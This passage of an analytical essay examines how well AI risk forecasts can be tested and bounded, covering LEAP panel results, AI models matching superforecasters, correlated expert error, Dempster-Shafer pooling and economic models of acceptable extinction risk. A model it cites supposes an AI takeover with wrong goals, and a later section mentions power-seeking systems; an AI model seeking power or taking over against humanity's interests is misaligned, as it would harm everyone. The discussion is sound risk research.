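| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most panellists) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most panellists) | passed in spring 2026 |
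| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that only a few months earlier, top human and AI forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026.

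Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an especially fast takeoff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. They have therefore been more accurate about AI's economic effects than about its capabilities, although the economic effects may just be slower to appear.

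Todd partly blames his early misses on uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other panellists did the same, many of their misses share a single cause, and their next forecasts won't necessarily be too slow.

Underestimating AI progress probably also means underestimating the risk, since LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely. But even if they were certain of rapid progress, the median expert's estimate for 2050 would rise only from 2% to 5%. None of the resolved questions tested how dangerous rapid progress would be.

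### How panellists changed their minds

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question it had asked about nine months earlier, in its first wave. Panellists forecast how important AI would be in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

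The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. About three quarters of participants moved by no more than one level, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

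The averages moved in the direction the earlier errors would suggest, but nobody can check the new averages until 2040. If the panel keeps raising its estimates in each wave, that will show the early ones were predictably too low. A single rise does not show this, because the same surprising news can raise everyone's estimates at once.

By the eighth wave, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than experts did. Their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. In the ninth wave, a few weeks later, their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was less than half the experts'. A belief in slower progress therefore doesn't seem to explain why superforecasters are less worried.

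### Language models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters on "dataset questions", drawn from data series such as share prices, and "market questions", drawn from prediction platforms. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model.

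The gap between AI models and superforecasters had closed by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.41). A sample too small to reveal a real difference could give the same result, but the institute says its evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

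Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although superforecasters do better in teams. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Dominus (2026) adds in *The Copier Line* that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

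Contests against current human forecasters also suggest that AI now forecasts about as well as they do. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. That margin is far too small to rule out luck, and it is down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still ranked above every bot.

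It is less clear how much of this skill would remain without other people's forecasts to start from. ForecastBench shows many of its entrants the current market price, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. On ForecastBench's index, always answering 50% scores 50 points. Dominus found that the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while simply submitting the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. (The superforecasters' median did better than the price, but not by enough to pass the corrected test.)

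Extinction has no comparable price for an AI forecaster to start from, because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

Forecasts about ForecastBench itself caused a separate dispute. In February 2026, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on AI forecasting in its summary of LEAP's fifth wave. Their median date for AI to beat the benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained that the summary omitted the full report's passage on how much respondents disagreed about what the milestone would mean. Many who gave early dates thought the benchmark's design favoured AI. It has many data-heavy questions, and it tests new systems every two weeks, so one could eventually pass by luck.

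This criticism is fair, because predicting that a test will be passed early is different from having a high opinion of the winner. But the arrival of parity in July 2026 suggests that even the superforecasters' date may be too late.

### Why a good record says little about a 3% risk

The 2022 tournament's median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Suppose researchers could test these figures with many questions, each about an independent event of the same kind, and none of the events happened. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no events in 38 questions would be 31%. That chance falls below the usual 5% threshold only after about 100 questions (0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%). Rejecting a rate of 0.38% by the same standard would take nearly 800 questions.

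Scoring the forecasts doesn't solve the problem. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If the true probability of an event is 3%, a forecast of 3% has an expected Brier score of 0.0291 and a forecast of 0.38% has one of 0.0298 (lower is better). The scores differ by only about 0.0007, although one forecast is eight times the other. Over 100 independent questions of this kind, the forecaster who says 0.38% would get the better score about 19% of the time. The log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily, but that forecaster would win just as often under it.

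The outcomes of real questions about AI are correlated, which makes the test even weaker. If the correlation between any two outcomes is just 0.05, 100 questions provide about as much information about the underlying rate as 17 independent ones.

The time horizon is another difficulty. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. That is a considerable advantage, but the tournament took place 78 years before 2100.

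Delayed rewards can also distort forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds that they reduce accuracy on Metaculus, where half of the forecasts studied covered less than 118 days, and suggests that longer-range forecasts will suffer more. It also suggests that people will overestimate many risks, because failures tend to become apparent sooner than uneventful success, so correctly predicting failure is rewarded earlier. Extinction creates the opposite incentive. A forecaster who cares only about their score should answer 0%, because they can't collect a score if extinction happens.

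### Early warnings and smaller harms

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. The results would show which kinds of forecaster predict AI best, and so whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. Extending this approach to distant questions is still an open problem, according to the review.

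Participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk tried to make the link to catastrophe explicit. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Such early-warning indicators help people decide in advance what evidence should change their estimates.

However, an indicator that everyone interprets the same way cannot show who was right. Suppose both sides agree that an indicator is ten times as likely to appear if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. If it appears, the sceptics' 0.12% rises to 1.2% and the concerned group's 20% rises to 71%, but the gap between them in log-odds stays the same. Scoring both sides on the indicator would be more useful if they gave it different probabilities. Even then, the score would only measure how well they forecast the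 indicator. They could still be wrong about how strongly it points to catastrophe.

Smaller disasters cause harm that people can count. LEAP's smaller event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) should also happen fairly soon if it happens at all. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the event, if it happens, would come by 2035.

But the forecasts for this smaller event are a poor guide to views on catastrophe. Superforecasters are less worried about catastrophe than experts are, yet they gave this event a slightly higher probability (70% against 62% by 2050). If it happens, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

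Harms measured annually provide more data. LEAP's experts expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly, or $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, they expect $46 billion with slow progress or $70 billion with rapid progress. Comparing these forecasts with actual losses can show whether experts understand how AI capabilities cause ordinary damage, but it does not test whether they understand how such damage could escalate to the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

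### Scoring people on each other's answers

Researchers can also ask forecasters to predict what other people will say. The LEAP survey did this by asking what share of its panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal criticises the question but reports the Forecasting Research Institute's defence of it. People may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but the institute can count the panel's votes. The method also limits the influence of a panellist who would call progress rapid whatever happened, because that person can still predict the others' views accurately.

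The disadvantage is that the answer mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. In one of titotal's examples, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 36%, well above the expert's own 23% for rapid progress.

People who predict their colleagues' views well may also share their mistakes. An AI researcher who guessed in December 2024 that others' median date for a solution to a famous mathematical problem was 2054 would have predicted the survey result correctly, but that date was off by decades.

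*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of forecasts about computers that might have experiences, tested whether respondents who predicted their peers' answers more accurately held different views from the rest. Only four of about 50 correlations were significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce two or three, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The survey measured this skill with just two questions, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

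### Conditional forecasts and the limits of AI forecasters

Conditional forecasts, such as the probability of catastrophe if AI progress is rapid, help policymakers compare possible futures, but they can be scored only if the condition comes true. If progress is rapid, nobody will find out whether the experts' estimates for slow progress were right.

AI forecasters could answer thousands of conditional questions cheaply. Alexander asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute how far the models' forecasting success would carry over to such questions. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

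Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. For example, weak regulation might allow both rapid AI progress and careless use of AI. Catastrophe would then be more likely in worlds with rapid progress even if speed itself added no danger, in which case slowing AI down without improving regulation would not help.

One proposed solution is to ask an AI for a separate forecast under every combination of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. The forecaster could then compare worlds that differ only in the speed of AI progress, provided the list included every condition that mattered. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI models can make such causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, which gives them the true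 distribution of outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

Alexander's third doubt is about forecasts of AI itself, because both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated how fast it would progress. Some of the experts he spoke to were not convinced that this reflects a problem specific to AI. If it does, the problem also affects the Automated AI Risk Outlook, whose language models must predict how quickly AI will improve before they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2050.

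## Can a combined estimate bound the risk?

An upper bound on the risk has to hold even if the experts behind it have made mistakes. Averaging their estimates cancels many individual mistakes, but it can't cancel a mistake that most of them share.

### Errors that experts share

Let an expert's error be the gap, in log-odds, between the expert's answer and the answer a perfect reasoner would give on today's evidence. If each of n experts has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the error in their average log-odds has variance

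σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n).

Adding experts shrinks only the second term. Suppose the average log-odds from 272 experts, the number MIT FutureTech surveyed, correspond to a probability of 5%. With σ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is about 2.0. If errors in either direction are equally likely, the 95% range for the right answer runs from about 0.3% to 46%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured σ or ρ for estimates of AI catastrophe.

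| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent experts | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 | 4.0% to 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 1.5% to 16% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.3% to 46% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1% to 68% |

The middle column uses an idea from Clemen and Winkler (1985), which *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes. They asked how many independent experts would be as informative as a panel with correlated errors. Here, for n experts whose errors have correlation ρ, the answer is n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts already give a range of 0.3% to 49%, so the other 262 add very little.

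The experts' answers do not reveal the shared part of their error, because that part shifts every answer in the same direction. In this example, a 95% confidence interval calculated like the Delphi study's, by resampling the answers, would run only from about 4.3% to 5.9%.

To estimate the correlation, researchers need past outcomes to compare with the forecasts, and for AI catastrophe there are none. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, notes that most mathematical methods for combining judgements assume independent experts. A practical reason to keep that assumption is that, according to *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, estimating skill and correlation from a short record can add enough error to make the combined forecast worse than a simple average.

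Shared error also affects the best single estimate. In the example, the right answer could be 41 percentage points above the panel's 5% but less than 5 points below it. Averaging over the possibilities gives about 9.5%, nearly twice the panel's figure.

### Errors in the argument

Even a careful calculation gives only the probability of a catastrophe if its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument is sound, so that

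P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk is one in a million. If the report's argument has a 0.1% chance of being unsound, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the total risk is about 11 in a million, of which 10 come from the possible flaw. In the paper's own example, allowing for a flaw raises an estimate of one in a billion to about one in a million.

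A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They also examine a safety analysis that put one risk to the Earth from a particle collider at Brookhaven below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

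Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth's survival as evidence, but only survivors can observe that the Earth has survived. Their corrected upper bound on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean the risk is high.

Independent arguments can reduce the problem. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any black holes would evaporate, then that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and finally that neutral, stable ones would already have destroyed stars we can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But arguments that AI is safe often share assumptions, such as that progress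 will be slow enough for people to correct mistakes, so they may fail together.

The correction matters most for extreme estimates. The table assumes a 10% chance that a forecaster's reasoning is unsound and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is.

| Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.38% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 86.5% |

The first row is close to the view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun (below 0.01%), and the last is close to that of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (above 95%), both as listed in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The second row is the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament.

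A low upper bound on the risk is harder to defend than a modest lower bound. Anyone who claims that the risk is below 0.1%, but admits a 10% chance of being wrong about how AI will develop, must also show that the risk would be below 1% in that case. A lower bound needs only one argument with a fair chance of being sound. If Carlsmith's six-step argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it is, the total risk is at least 2.5%. Both of those inputs are personal judgements, and a sceptic who gives the argument a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sound gets a lower bound of only 0.005%.

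### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued October 2026) that governments should not rely on such figures at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

The inductive way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Possible comparisons for AI include extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. According to the essay, we can't infer from any of them whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

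The deductive method calculates the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because physics relates an asteroid's size to the damage it does, and thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and no comparable theory covers either.

That leaves subjective estimates, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. If their log-odds were roughly normal, that implies a standard deviation of about 3, so the σ of 2 used above was not especially pessimistic. In their written reasons, participants speculated about how AI might behave but gave few quantitative models.

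Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show these estimates are reliable, because scoring barely penalises people who overestimate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that a judge would need about 100 million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure of seeing the first outscore the second.

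Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. So this kind of overestimation can be detected in principle, though no one has 1,000 resolved questions about AI with probabilities that low.

The essay also gives reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Among AI safety researchers, stating a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Combining forecasts doesn't correct these biases if most forecasters share them.

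Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on political grounds. They hold that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They accept forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise, and companies using the results, but they object to a government banning the open release of AI models, for example, because of a risk estimate it can't explain to the people the ban harms.

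### How far a question can move the answer

The strongest evidence of unreliability comes from an experiment with question wording. The Forecasting Research Institute, the parent organisation of the 2022 tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

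titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes this drop of almost six orders of magnitude to anchoring, in which people's guesses stay close to the first numbers that come to mind. Percentages suggest figures between 1 and 100, while "1 in X" suggests lotteries and lightning. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a huge factor. The respondents were members of the public, and experts who have thought about AI for years may be steadier, but most surveys of experts also ask for percentages.

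Modesty can have a similar effect. In one of titotal's examples, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption, so he gives it a 5% chance over 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Allowing for errors in an argument can lead to the same mistake if people give P(X | not A) a high value just because they are unsure of it. Geological records limit that value for a volcano, but there is no such record for AI, so forecasters can disagree about the value by several orders of magnitude without any of them making an obvious error.

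Data on smaller disasters give limited help in bounding the risk. titotal extrapolates a power law fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance that an attack will kill everyone within 50 years. The extrapolation extends about seven orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the line curves down slightly over that range, the probability is at least a thousand times lower.

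Groupthink would produce shared errors, which averaging cannot remove. For example, a well-known researcher might guess 5%. Other researchers would read the figure and stay close to it, and newcomers would then take the agreement as evidence. titotal suggests that if the first guess had been 0.1%, the community might have settled there instead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect published medians to influence future tournaments similarly, particularly when forecasters earn rewards for predicting each other's answers.

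### What refusing a number leaves

Governments still have to decide whether to restrict AI, even if the risk estimates are unreliable. Suppose a restriction would halve the risk of catastrophe but have drawbacks as bad as a 1% risk of catastrophe. A government that weighs the two and declines to act is behaving as if the risk were below 2%, even if it never states a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also make implicit estimates when they say that even superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, and that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Both are judgements about probabilities that nobody can derive from a reference class or a theory.

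A commenter on the essay argued that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, it could be higher or lower than the surveys suggest. The essay considers only reasons for overestimation because it holds that people who want to limit others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That principle is about who must justify a policy and isn't evidence that the risk is low.

Numbers also make disagreements easier to see. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would use the word only for a figure about a thousand times lower, cite this as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. But without the number, nobody would have noticed that they meant such different things by "optimist". Repeated numerical forecasts also let researchers track changes in opinion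 and score the forecasts that resolve early, although a good score on those is little evidence of accuracy about extinction.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to a different article by the same two critics, disputes the idea that policymakers can label some risks "speculative" and then give them low priority. The label describes how good the evidence is, and a risk with poor evidence may still be large.

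A harder objection to answer, from another reader, is that it is unclear what "no mitigation" would mean for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. A forecast of climate damage, by contrast, can use a clear baseline in which nobody tries to cut emissions. The Delphi study tried to define a baseline by asking experts to assume no new AI-specific safeguards. Most p(doom) figures come without a stated assumption about mitigation, so a ceiling on one of them might apply only if society responds as the forecaster expects.

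### Reporting ignorance separately

A probability of 5% can come from strong evidence that a disaster is unlikely or from almost no evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes two further measures to distinguish these cases. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it.

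Lohn illustrates Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. At most four sides can have a star, because two are blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. A person who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

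For AI, an expert would divide a total of 1 between certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn converts the three numbers to a probability with C/(C + N). Two experts could therefore both say 25% but differ greatly in how ignorant they are. One might have C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance, while the other has C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 and is ignorant about the rest. The conversion fails if an expert sees no evidence against catastrophe, because it gives 100% however weak the evidence for catastrophe is.

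An analyst combines two independent experts' answers by multiplying each part of one by each part of the other. When one part supports catastrophe and the other supports safety, their product counts as conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule adds it to ignorance. Lohn applies both rules to two experts, one 15% and the other 20% confident of catastrophe.

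| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ignorance | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| all certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| all certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

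The same two answers therefore give a Belief from 0.03 to 0.32 and a Plausibility from 0.04 to 1. In the first row, Belief is high because there is no evidence against catastrophe and only one of the experts needs to be right (1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32). In the second row, each expert supplies separate evidence of safety, so the combined figure is lower than either expert's answer.

Larger panels make the problem worse. If 272 experts each had a Belief of 1% and left the other 99% uncommitted, treating them as independent would give a combined Belief of 93%. If they instead assigned that 99% to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule would give practically zero. Neither result is credible, because AI experts have mostly read the same arguments. Lohn recommends a logarithmic pool for experts who judge the same evidence. For the two experts with 30% reliability, it gives a Belief of 0.052 and a Plausibility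 of 0.75.

Lohn notes in a footnote that the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, and defines this as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. In the standard sense, which Genest used, it means that pooling the estimates and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. Lohn's definition also doesn't distinguish the logarithmic pool from a simple average. If three experts say 10%, 20% and 60%, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 37.5%. So does averaging each of the first two with the third and then averaging those results. The slip doesn't affect the figures in the table.

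Lohn acknowledges that the choice of combination rule changes the answer, that no rule is always best, and that some produce paradoxes. Lohn also cautions that experts' statements about the strength of evidence deserve as much scepticism as their probabilities, and may be less accurate because analysts have had less practice making such statements. When experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility are not necessarily lower and upper bounds on the probability. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, and for that it may be enough to ask each expert how strong the evidence is on each side and publish the answers without combining them.

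### When a decision needs a bound

Many decisions don't need a bound. Suppose a precaution halves the risk of catastrophe but has drawbacks as bad as a 3-percentage-point risk of catastrophe. It is worthwhile if the risk is above 6%. The illustrative range of 0.3% to 46% extends to both sides of 6%, but someone who goes by expected harm would take the precaution because the average is 9.5%. If the drawbacks were only as bad as a 0.1-point risk, the precaution would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.2%, which includes the whole range.

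Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of roughly this second kind, which would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways agreed, but asked whether policies should also be adequate if the risk is high. Modest measures may be worth taking when the risk is negligible but still be inadequate if it is high.

A bound is needed when someone sets a limit that the risk must not exceed. Ord and colleagues worked through an example for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They found no good reason to be that confident and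 called for more analysis before the collider ran.

No survey of AI experts could show that a risk is below such a low limit. Even if every expert answered "one in ten million", a small chance that they all share a mistake would outweigh that figure.

### How much risk a planner would accept

The limit is also uncertain. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate the greatest extinction risk that a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in return for faster growth. They assume that without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no extinction risk. With a takeover, there is a probability p that the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies at once. Otherwise, the AI serves humanity indefinitely and consumption grows by 30% a year.

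The planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year and counts extinction as zero. If W₀ is total well-being without a takeover and W₁ is total well-being after a successful one, the greatest acceptable risk is

p* = 1 − W₀/W₁.

Well-being at any moment is (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), where C is consumption and η again measures aversion to risk. With the baseline η of 1.5, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and discussion both give 0.28%.) The limit is about 45% with η = 1 and about 0.001% with η = 2.

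The limit varies so much because well-being has a maximum when η is above 1, and in the baseline people are already very close to that maximum. If today's consumption provides 99.5% of the maximum, even unlimited wealth adds only half a percentage point, which cannot justify much risk of losing everything. When η is 1, well-being has no maximum, so thirty per cent growth justifies a large risk.

How close people are to the maximum depends on today's value of C. The paper describes C as a multiple of a subsistence level, at which well-being is zero. But its published results imply that C is about 47,000 today, which looks more like a yearly income in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. Setting C to 100 in the same formulas raises the acceptable risk considerably.

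| Risk aversion η | Acceptable risk, as published | Acceptable risk if people now consume 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.54% |

The comparison with experts' estimates therefore depends heavily on the model's inputs. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates for extinction from AI were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Both are above the published baseline of 0.28% but below 6.2%. The tournament figures also include the chance that no AI takes over this century, whereas the planner's limit applies once a takeover happens, so estimates conditional on a takeover would be higher.

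The model leaves out some benefits of AI, such as lower mortality from other causes. Including them would raise the acceptable risk. The model also uses η for both risk aversion and willingness to trade present against future consumption, although people may feel differently about the two. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this, and say their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion.

A planner who accepts a risk may also sacrifice a great deal to reduce it. With η = 1, the planner who would accept a 45% risk would also give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would do both because the future after a successful takeover is so valuable in this version. The case for spending on safety therefore depends less on η than the case for or against building the technology does.

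### The precautionary argument

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) tries to justify concern without a precise estimate. Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An emergency department, for example, accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Price argues that critics who dismiss extinction risk from AI need to meet a similarly high standard of proof, because wrongly ignoring the risk could kill eight billion people.

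The explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how confident an official estimate can be. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Engineers at the company that made part of the booster rockets had warned against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them.

Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. The comparison depends on what counts as a flight. If each release of a new AI model counts as one, the limit applies to each release separately, and the total risk can grow with the number of releases. If the whole development of AI counts as one flight, the limit is far stricter than what people demand of aviation as a whole, which has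 several serious accidents a year.

A well-known objection is that this reasoning would let anyone justify any sacrifice by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but a large enough reward outweighs any fixed small probability. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same error in arguments that count every possible future life as lost in an extinction. Such arguments would make preventing extinction everyone's top priority, however small the risk.

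Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of most published figures, but the reply works only for someone who trusts them enough to accept a lower bound on the risk. Critics can respond that a figure of 1% may reflect little more than reluctance to say zero. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to arguments that assign a "nontrivial" probability to an implausible claim without substantial new evidence, and then rely on the size of the stakes. On this view, the probability itself needs an extensive argument. Price's emphasis on listening to experts partly answers this objection, since a warning from leading researchers is some evidence, but relevant experts disagree about AI.

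Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection, that their own method can't completely rule out a dropped pencil destroying the world. They reply that nobody knows of a mechanism by which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel. For AI, people have described mechanisms in some detail, such as systems that seek power or help to build biological weapons. Restrictions on AI could also backfire, for instance by moving development to less careful groups. The risks of AI and of restricting it need not cancel, but precaution alone can't show which is larger.

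The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Price puts it on people who would set the risk aside, because ignoring a correct warning could do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who would restrict AI, because the restrictions are certain to do some harm and their benefits are uncertain. Price himself notes that criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. Which rule suits AI depends on how much harm a particular restriction would do and how far it would reduce the risk. A policy that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% prevents as much expected harm as one that lowers it from 1% to zero, so even a reliable upper or lower bound on the total risk would not settle how far a restriction would reduce it.
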